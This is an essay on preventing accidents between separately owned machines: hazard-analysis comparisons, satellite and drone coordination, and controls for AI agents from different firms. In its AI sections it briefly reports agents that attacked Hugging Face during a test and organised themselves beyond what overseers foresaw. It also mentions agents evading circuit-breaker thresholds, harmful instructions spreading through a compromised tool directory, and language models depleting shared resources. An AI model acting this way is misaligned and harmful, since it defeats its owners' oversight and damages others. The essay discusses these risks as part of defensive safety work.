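An analysis depends on who does it, which is a practical problem when systems have separate owners. The 2017 version of the *Sewol* study found that each set of recommendations reflected its analyst's focus and knowledge. After a collision between company A's truck and company B's forklift, an analyst who knew only the truck might therefore miss a remedy available to B. If each company commissioned its own CAST analysis, the two reports would probably differ even if both analysts were honest. A joint team could at least discuss the differences before either company used them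 against the other.

### Two hazard analyses of one braking system

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a long-established way to look for hazards before an accident. The analyst considers how each component of a system could fail and what would follow. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to a car system that warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher completed the STPA first, and a second then carried out the FMEA without seeing the STPA results.

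The STPA listed 22 hazards and the FMEA 21. According to the paper's text, 13 were common to both and nine were unique to STPA. But its detailed list matches 13 FMEA hazards to only 11 STPA hazards, because two STPA hazards each cover two FMEA hazards. By that list, STPA alone found 11 hazards and FMEA alone found eight. The counts below follow the list and the paper's percentages. A hazard can belong to more than one type.

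| Type of hazard | Found by both | STPA only | FMEA only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Component failure | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Interaction between components | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| All hazards | 11 | 11 | 8 |

A company that used only STPA would have missed eight of the 30 distinct hazards, and one that used only FMEA would have missed 11. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the methods complemented each other. The results contradict some STPA supporters' claim that traditional methods cannot identify software errors, although the FMEA in this study included a version adapted for software.

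STPA explained causes better than FMEA did. The STPA analyst listed missing, corrupted and delayed signals for particular commands, while the FMEA contained general entries such as "architecture erroneous or software failure". The difference matters for systems with several owners. The truck and the forklift collided because of a delayed message, and an engineer who reads only "software failure" would not know to check for one.

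However, each method had only one analyst, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of industry experience, and the STPA analyst had five years of research experience. This difference could have favoured either method. The FMEA analyst might have found more because of long practice, or the STPA analyst might have written fuller explanations out of academic habit.

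*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* reaches a clearer conclusion about another method, functional hazard analysis, in which the analyst considers how each function of a system could go wrong. It finds that STPA is the better choice for systems made up of several interacting, software-intensive systems. One of its criteria was how well each method dealt with properties that arise from interactions, which STPA was designed to handle. The finding is therefore most useful to people who already know that interactions are their main concern.

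### Tests of the methods for several controllers

The extensions of STPA for systems with several controllers have had less independent testing. Johnson compared STPA-Coordination with an official functional hazard analysis of plans to bring unmanned aircraft into military and civil flight operations. He reported that his method gave additional insights into hazardous coordination and what to recommend. Kopeikin's trial of STPA-Teaming also added causes to those found in an earlier analysis.

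Both men were testing methods they had developed themselves, in theses that Leveson supervised. The findings may still be right, and the inventor of a method is often the only person who knows it well enough to try it. But a second analyst has the advantage of building on the first analysis, and the inventor also knows which kinds of finding would count as an improvement. Johnson's Patriot study has the same weakness.

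Counting only new findings also leaves out what a method missed. The braking study is more informative because it counts what each method missed. A reader who learnt only that STPA had found 11 new hazards would think much better of STPA than one who also knew what it had missed. A fairer test of STPA-Coordination would give several independent teams the same description of a drone operation. Half the teams would use ordinary STPA and half the extension, and experts would judge the results without knowing which method had produced them.

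The time the analysis takes is also uncertain. Pennington and colleagues, including Johnson, noted that the earliest steps of their 54-hour modelling job may have taken longer because the modeller was still learning. They listed easier revision among the benefits, along with traceability, which lets engineers follow a hazard to the related design decisions. These benefits are a reasonable reply to the worry that separate owners would have to redo the analysis whenever one of them changed its software. The time saved depends on how long a revision takes, but the 54 hours cover only building the model.

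### Long lists and missing probabilities

FMEA helps engineers decide which hazards to deal with first. The analyst scores each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, then multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 125. STPA has no equivalent step. Sulaman and colleagues count this scoring as an advantage of FMEA, and also note that the large number of causes made one of STPA's steps hard to carry out. Pennington's analysis of the loyal wingman, with its 290 scenarios and causal factors, suggests how large the task can become.

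Defenders of STPA reply that FMEA is the method that produces long lists, because its analysts start with every possible component failure, including those that lead to no hazard. The two lists in the braking study were almost the same length, so the study supports neither side on this point.

Priority numbers can also rank a nuisance above a failure that could cause a fatal crash. Suppose an unwarranted collision warning has a severity of 2 and a probability of 5, while a complete loss of braking has a severity of 5 and a probability of 1. If both have a detectability score of 2, multiplying the three scores gives 20 for the warning and 10 for the loss of braking. Engineers can avoid this by considering severity separately, but they then have to use their own judgement, as an STPA analyst does when ranking scenarios by loss.

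A more serious objection is that an STPA doesn't give a regulator a probability to check, whereas a fault tree does. Kroll and colleagues argue that such figures often create an illusion of control. Organisations multiply the low failure rates that manufacturers claim for their components, get a tiny number, and then ignore the risk. The rates usually assume proper maintenance, which may not happen.

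This is a good argument against invented probabilities, but some probabilities can be measured. At the warehouse junction, an STPA would identify a late claim as a hazard without estimating how often it occurs. If B's records show that one claim in 1,000 takes longer than a second, and the forklift crosses 200 times a day, the truck will fail to stop in time about once every five days. A and B have little reason to choose between the two methods, because they can use the STPA to identify which delay to measure and the measurement to see that the problem is urgent.

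### Applications to AI

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI systems are less novel than many AI safety researchers assume, and that lessons from older disasters apply to them. They point to features AI development shares with earlier accidents, such as constant rush, weak internal controls and a culture in which nobody wants to hear bad news. These parallels between organisations are a good reason to expect that an analysis of companies and managers will carry over to AI, but they can't establish whether the detailed steps of STPA work as well on an AI model as on a brake controller.

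Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, applied those steps to the risk of people losing control of AI systems. They wrote prompts for each part of the control loop, covering the controller's decision rule and process model, the controlled process, the actuators and sensors, and delays. A safety engineer can use the prompts to look for ways an AI component might cause a loss of control. Their worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

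The prompts cover a simple control loop during normal operation. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully addressed systems with several AI agents, systems with no single controller, systems in which people and AI share control, or AI that modifies its own training. Most multi-owner systems fall into at least one of these groups. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, organised themselves into a structure that did not exist when the test began, so an analyst could not have drawn it in advance. The analyst could still have drawn OpenAI's control over the whole test, including who could stop it and what information they would use to decide, and several of the failures occurred in that part of the structure.

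Barrett and colleagues also say it is an open question whether their framework could apply to AI much more capable than today's, and that there can be no evidence for this yet. Kroll and colleagues would rather leave such systems aside, because they think speculation about future inventions distracts from risks in systems people already use. The disagreement matters little for a warehouse or a taxi fleet, but it matters more for a developer whose next model may behave differently from the one it analysed, because an STPA of the old model may be out of date when the new one goes into use.

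### Does using the method prevent accidents?

The comparisons above measure how many causes or hazards analysts listed, how much they agreed and how long they took, but not whether fewer people got hurt afterwards. Finding more causes or hazards does not guarantee fewer injuries, because the extra ones may be trivial or the company may not act on them.

Safety engineers in dangerous industries have used STAMP and STPA for many years. This suggests that they find the methods useful, but it does not show that the methods work, because people also stick with methods that do not. Kroll and colleagues criticise AI developers for adopting risk-reduction rituals that nobody has validated, and the same standard should apply to STPA.

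Serious accidents are too rare for a simple trial to show whether STPA prevents them. Suppose ten warehouses use STPA and ten similar ones do not, and a warehouse normally has one serious injury every ten years. Even if STPA halved injuries, over ten years the first group would have about five and the second about ten, a difference that could easily arise by chance. To settle the question, a trial would need hundreds of sites or would have to run much longer than most software stays in use.

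A more practical test would use near misses, which are more frequent. Before the machines start work, one team would complete an STPA and another an FMEA, and both would leave their lists with a third party. Each time a truck entered the junction without permission or stopped too late, someone outside both teams would check which list included that scenario. A and B could run this test in a single warehouse within months if both agreed to report every near miss, including embarrassing ones.

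## How can separate owners prevent accidents together?

Companies A and B would have to agree on much more than reporting near misses to prevent collisions at the warehouse junction. Owners whose machines share a space usually need five things: a rule on who gives way, shared information about where everything is, a right to stop dangerous activity, notice of changes, and someone who checks. Satellite operators, drone companies and firms that use AI agents have each arranged some of these.

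### A rule on who gives way

In late August 2019, US Air Force data suggested that Aeolus, a European satellite that measured winds, might collide the following Monday with Starlink 44, one of SpaceX's first 60 internet satellites. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2019) reports that it contacted SpaceX, which replied within a day that it did not plan to act. ESA moves a satellite when the probability of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. The estimate passed that limit on Thursday evening and had reached about 1 in 1,000 by Sunday. On Monday morning Aeolus fired its thrusters to climb 350 metres and passed safely over Starlink 44.

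No traffic rule settled which satellite should move, so the operators negotiated by email. SpaceX's refusal to move was useful because ESA could plan its manoeuvre knowing where Starlink 44 would be. But SpaceX had given that answer before the estimated collision risk passed ESA's limit. According to a press report, *European satellite in near collision with SpaceX Starlink craft* (2019), SpaceX blamed a bug in its on-call system for its team's failure to respond to the growing risk.

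NASA's *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement* with SpaceX, signed in January 2021, replaced this kind of negotiation with a fixed rule. Starlink satellites can assess a risk and move by themselves, so they give way, and NASA keeps its spacecraft on their planned paths unless SpaceX tells it otherwise. This rule works even if nobody communicates during an encounter, whereas TCAS has to exchange messages to decide which aircraft climbs.

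The rule fails when a Starlink satellite cannot move, for instance because of broken thrusters. NASA must then move its own spacecraft, but to do so it needs to know about the fault. SpaceX has agreed to report such satellites "as soon as practical", with no fixed deadline. If a satellite breaks down shortly before a close approach, both spacecraft may stay on course because each operator expects the other to move.

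Agreements between pairs of operators also become impractical as the number of operators grows, since fifty operators would need 1,225 of them. Ma, in *Chinese operators respond after SpaceX flags satellite close approach*, reports that SpaceX disclosed about 145,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the first half of 2025, or about 800 a day. A general rule that the satellite with automatic avoidance gives way would cover many encounters, but not those between two fleets that both have it.

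### A common picture

An operator cannot steer a satellite away from an object it does not know about. SpaceX estimated that on 12 December 2025, a satellite from a Chinese launch two days earlier passed within about 200 metres of a Starlink satellite. *Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says* quotes Michael Nicolls of SpaceX, who wrote that as far as the company knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with satellites already in orbit.

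The launch company, CAS Space, replied that it always chooses launch times that avoid known satellites. It added that if the approach happened about 48 hours after the satellites separated from the rocket, its mission was already over and further coordination was up to the satellites' operators. Ma also quotes an executive of Emposat, which tracked and controlled nearly all the new satellites. The executive thought the distance needed checking because the US can only observe Chinese satellites from outside.

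The astronomer Jonathan McDowell agrees in Jonathan's Space Report (2026) that launch checks don't usually extend to two days after launch. He adds that US tracking data came too late for SpaceX to move its satellite. The first days in orbit were therefore a boundary area in Leplat's sense, and a rule on who gives way would not have helped.

Five days before launching new satellites, SpaceX sends NASA their simulated paths, and NASA can ask SpaceX to avoid certain launch times. SpaceX knew of no similar exchange for the Chinese launch.

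Operators may also judge the risk of the same close approach differently if their data differ. *ESA spacecraft dodges potential collision with Starlink satellite* reports that a service using public orbit data put the probability of a collision involving Aeolus below one in a million. ESA and SpaceX had access to data about ten times more accurate. An operator with only the public figures would have seen no reason to act.

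Owners with good data can still disagree about when a risk is large enough to require a warning. China complained to the UN Secretary-General that two Starlink satellites had approached its space station in 2021. The US replied, as quoted in The Space Review, that neither approach met the criteria for an emergency warning and that it knew of no Chinese attempt to contact the operator. The two governments lacked a common threshold, and apparently also lacked a contact procedure that both would use before complaining.

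### How drone services exchange flight plans

Drone operators can share flight plans before take-off using ASTM F3548, a technical standard for the companies that provide their traffic services. An operator's service describes a planned flight as a series of blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time. It checks a shared directory to find which other services have plans nearby, then gets the details directly from those services. If one operator has reserved the air above a street from 10:00 to 10:04 and another plans to use it from 10:03, the second must change its route or time unless its flight has priority, as an emergency flight might.

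Two services could still check at the same moment, find the same block empty and both claim it. To prevent this, each plan has a version number, and a service that registers a new plan must supply the current numbers of all the neighbouring plans. If another service has just registered or changed a plan, the numbers will not match, and the directory rejects the new plan until its service has checked again.

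In July 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration cleared two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to share airspace near Dallas using traffic services of this type. The exchange keeps planned flights apart, so it can't protect a drone from anything that has not filed a plan. In October 2025, for example, two Amazon delivery drones hit a crane in Tolleson, Arizona. If a drone leaves its reserved blocks in flight, its service must alert the other services, but their drones still need another way to avoid it.

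### A right to stop

An owner can stop its own machines, but preventing an accident may require stopping someone else's. Satellite operators have almost no way to do this because a satellite in orbit cannot stop, so the best time to intervene is before launch. Under the 2021 agreement between NASA and SpaceX, NASA can request a change to a launch time, and SpaceX must make reasonable efforts to accommodate it.

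Operators of shared software platforms can slow or suspend any agent that uses their platform. Reid and colleagues recommend circuit breakers, automatic limits like those that pause trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. They also propose a delay before large transactions become final, so that an owner has time to cancel them.

They argue that a circuit breaker's trigger must be secret, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below it. Secrecy is reasonable for a market, but suddenly halting machines such as trucks can itself be dangerous, so the owners need to know what may cause a halt and what each machine will do. A safer arrangement might keep the exact threshold secret but publish the stopping procedure and test it.

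### Notice of changes

Agreements between owners also go out of date. Under the 2021 agreement, NASA must contact SpaceX if it needs to manoeuvre within 24 hours and nobody has yet checked the manoeuvre for collisions. It must also try to give at least eight hours' warning of an emergency change. If either party changes how it avoids collisions, however, it only has to give notice "as soon as possible". A software update that made Starlink satellites react later could therefore be in use before NASA had studied it.

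The notice must also reach the machine that acts on it. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then realises during a negotiation lasting several days that it meant $10,000. The company corrects the limit in its own records, but the agent checked its authority only at the start. The agent therefore agrees to a price above the new limit, and the seller relies on the deal. The agent should have checked its authority again just before committing.

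### Safety certificates with conditions

Machines can make some of these checks themselves while they run. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp developed conditional safety certificates for systems that connect to each other in use. Engineers work out in advance what each machine can guarantee and under what conditions. Some conditions are guarantees the machine needs from other machines, and others are facts it must confirm for itself, such as the state of its brakes. When two machines connect, they exchange guarantees, and each selects the best mode of operation whose conditions hold.

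At the junction, company A's truck must stop within 10 metres of where it was when company B sent its claim. The truck's certificate might list three modes.

| What the forklift guarantees | Truck's maximum speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Claims arrive within 1 second | 5 metres per second | 10 metres |
| Claims arrive within 2 seconds | 3.6 metres per second | 9.8 metres |
| Nothing | Walking pace | Depends on what the truck's own sensors can see |

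The two faster modes also require the truck to confirm that it can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared. If its tyres wear down, it loses both modes and slows to walking pace, even though the forklift has not changed. These modes would have prevented the original collision, because B's specification allowed two seconds and the truck would not have approached at full speed.

Switching between modes creates a new hazard. Suppose B's network becomes busy and the forklift can promise only two seconds, but the truck is still travelling at 5 metres per second. If a claim takes the full two seconds, the truck needs 15 metres to stop and ends up 5 metres inside the junction. The forklift must therefore keep its old promise, or stay out of the junction, until the truck confirms that it has slowed down.

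The certificates also depend on engineers foreseeing the relevant conditions and defining them the same way. If A counts the one second from when the forklift decides to cross and B counts it from when the message leaves, both can meet their certificates and still collide. B could also promise more than its system can deliver.

### Someone who checks

Someone has to test whether owners' systems work as promised. The Office of Space Commerce, a US government office, agreed to evaluate SpaceX's collision-avoidance software without payment by either side, according to its *NOAA, SpaceX Enter Cooperative Agreement for Automated Collision Avoidance R&D*. Other operators cannot easily evaluate the software themselves, although their satellites' safety depends on it. The agreement is not evidence that the software works, and other operators would need to see the results.

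A checker should also test agents from different owners together. Reid and colleagues propose that organisations on a shared platform do this through joint tests in the same simulated environment. An organisation without access to such tests can build imitations of other firms' agents, but these will reflect its own assumptions.

Even a good joint test becomes outdated. In another example, a booking agent passes a test alongside a few others, but six months later it is competing with dozens for the same places.

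The NASA agreement also requires both parties to help with any investigation of an accident or a close call, which can reveal a flaw before anyone gets hurt.

### Controls for AI agents from different organisations

Agents from different organisations have the same five needs, but they can also exchange instructions, make purchases and find new tools while they work. Reid and colleagues identify several conditions that make failures more likely. Agents may attach different meanings to a word such as "deadline", even in a standard message. Neither organisation can inspect the other's agents or logs. Once an agent has placed an order or sent out data, its owner cannot undo the action alone.

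The agents may also react to the same signal at the same time. If one seller cuts its price slightly, thousands of buyers' agents might all switch to it, drive up its price, and then all switch to the next seller. Automated trading contributed to the US stock market crash of May 2010, which temporarily erased about $1 trillion in value.

The table groups their main controls by who could apply them. Every participant in a shared platform accepts its rules, but no one sets rules for everyone on the open internet.

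| Possible failure | Control | On a shared platform | On the open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents interpret a term differently | Shared definitions and message formats | Participants agree on them; the platform enforces formats | Only volunteers adopt them |
| An agent makes an unauthorised deal | Human approval; time to cancel | The owner and the platform | The owner can require approval |
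| Harmful instructions spread between agents | Filters, few permissions, signed tools | The owner and the platform | Owners and tool publishers |
| Nobody can reconstruct what happened | Verified identities and a shared log | The platform and all participants | No party can identify every agent |
| Many agents exhaust a resource or disrupt a market | Quotas, delays and circuit breakers | The platform | No party can stop agents across platforms |
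| One agent poses as many | Link each identity to a verified owner | The platform | No trusted issuer exists yet |

An agent's identity has to be traceable to a person or organisation that others can verify. The participants could then keep a signed, shared log, much like Audita's. Reid and colleagues note that a signature proves only that the participant vouched for the record, not that the recorded action happened.

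Logs help after an incident, but someone also has to watch the agents while they run. One owner might see a single odd request and ignore it, while the platform could see the same request spreading through 50 companies. Reid and colleagues therefore propose that participants share monitoring data and incident reports with the platform. Firms may resist this because the data reveal how they do business, so the platform has to make sharing a condition of entry.

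Much of the evidence behind this list comes from simulations and security demonstrations, which show what can go wrong better than how often it will. Few of the controls have been tested between real competitors.

### What no existing party can supply

On the open internet, an owner can restrict its own agent but can't find out who is behind every agent its agent meets. Technical standards for digital identity exist, but Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted body that issues identities to agents. The closest comparison they find is Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues the free certificates websites need for encrypted connections and has become almost universal.

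This problem already exists on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had more than 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners that researchers could find. If one owner can create hundreds of agents that praise each other, a high reputation score means little. Withdrawing a stolen or outdated identity is also difficult, because no central provider is in contact with everyone who might rely on it.

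Nobody can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms, because each operator can close only its own service. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a wider halt by mistake. Nobody can monitor the whole population of agents either. Reid and colleagues suggest that a government-funded standards body might be best placed to organise the identity system, but say that none has taken this on.

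### Why an owner may leave safety to others

These gaps persist partly because an owner pays the full cost of a safeguard but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose accidents at the junction cost A and B €10,000 a year each, and either company can buy a safeguard for €6,000 a year. The table shows each company's annual gain or loss compared with doing nothing, in thousands of euros, with A's result first.

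| | Neither buys | Only A buys | Only B buys | Both buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each safeguard prevents half the losses | 0, 0 | −1, +5 | +5, −1 | +4, +4 |
| One safeguard prevents all the losses | 0, 0 | +4, +10 | +10, +4 | +4, +4 |

In the top row, each company is €1,000 better off without a safeguard, whatever the other does. So neither buys one, although each would gain €4,000 if both did. In general, this happens when a safeguard costs more than it saves its owner but less than it saves everyone combined.

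The bottom row describes the original junction problem, where either a faster message or a slower truck was enough to prevent the accident. Each company would rather buy the safeguard itself than let the accidents continue, but would prefer that the other buy it, so both may wait. Once they have agreed who will act, neither has a reason to break the agreement.

The NASA–SpaceX rule resembles the bottom row because, if NASA's spacecraft will hold its course, SpaceX protects its own satellite by moving. Publishing orbit data is closer to the top row because an operator gives up some secrecy and much of the benefit goes to others.

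Voluntary restraint is especially unstable when firms compete. Reid and colleagues point out that a firm whose agents use a shared resource sparingly will quickly lose out to firms whose agents do not. In simulations they cite, language models managing fisheries and pastures usually exhausted them quickly, even though a sustainable strategy was available. Studies of human communities have found that shared resources can last when use is monitored, quotas are enforceable and penalties increase with repeated violations.

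### Contracts, insurance, standards and regulation

A contract suits two companies that know each other. In the top row of the payoff table, a penalty of more than €1,000 for not having the safeguard would make buying it the better choice for both. Someone would have to check that the safeguard was installed and working.

The NASA agreement has much weaker terms. It requires only "reasonable efforts", creates no new legal claims, and lets either party leave with 180 days' notice. These terms are probably enough for the rule on who moves, because both parties benefit from following it. They would protect NASA poorly if the rule required SpaceX to do something expensive that mainly helped NASA. If the two sides cannot resolve a dispute, however, a NASA official issues a written decision, which a court can review.

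Insurers can reward safeguards with lower premiums, but only if they receive enough of the benefit. In the top row, an insurer that covers only A's losses saves €5,000 when A buys the safeguard, so it cannot afford a discount that covers the €6,000 cost. An insurer that covers both companies saves €10,000, so it can afford the discount. Liability rules that make A pay for B's losses have a similar effect. Insurers also need data to set the discount, and there may be little for a new type of machine.

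Companies that have never met can coordinate through a shared standard that specifies which machine gives way and what each message means. They have good reason to follow it when they benefit from doing what everyone else does. But a standard alone cannot make a company pay for a safeguard that mainly protects others. A warehouse owner or a regulator can require the safeguard by admitting only machines that meet the standard.

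Regulation can bind owners who are strangers or competitors, but only where the regulator has authority. Ma reports that no binding international framework governs space traffic, so neither an American nor a Chinese regulator could have imposed a common procedure on both companies in December 2025. The Emposat executive thought governments would have to negotiate one.

Where owners only need to agree on roles, a standard or contract is the most practical way to prevent accidents. A safeguard that costs its owner more than it saves them is best required by law or as a condition of entry. Insurance can strengthen either approach, but it can't replace a rule for which truck should stop.

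### Does a central coordinator create a shared point of failure?

A single coordinator seems to solve many of these problems, because one computer could direct both the truck and the forklift, keep one picture of the warehouse and stop everything in an emergency. But if the coordinator fails or an attacker takes it over, every machine is affected at once. Reid and colleagues describe how a compromised public directory of software tools could pass harmful instructions to agents at dozens of otherwise unconnected organisations.

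Duplicating the coordinator helps with some failures. A coordinator that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. Two that fail independently would both be down at once for only about half a minute a year. But if they run the same software, one faulty update can stop both.

How dangerous a failure is also depends on what the coordinator does. The drone directory helps services find each other's plans but does not steer the drones. If it stops working, services cannot register new flights, but drones already in the air still have their reserved blocks. Similarly, SpaceX agreed to work with NASA on a backup way to deliver position data in case their usual website is unavailable.

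Shared failures can also happen without a coordinator. Agents from different firms may use the same AI model and make the same mistake together, and without a coordinator nobody may notice the pattern. The objection therefore justifies limiting a coordinator's powers and planning for its loss, but it does little to justify having no coordinator.

Each machine needs a way to stay safe when the coordinator sends no messages, such as the truck's walking-pace mode. A and B could test this by switching the coordinator off during a quiet shift, with nobody near the junction, and checking that both machines still stop in time.
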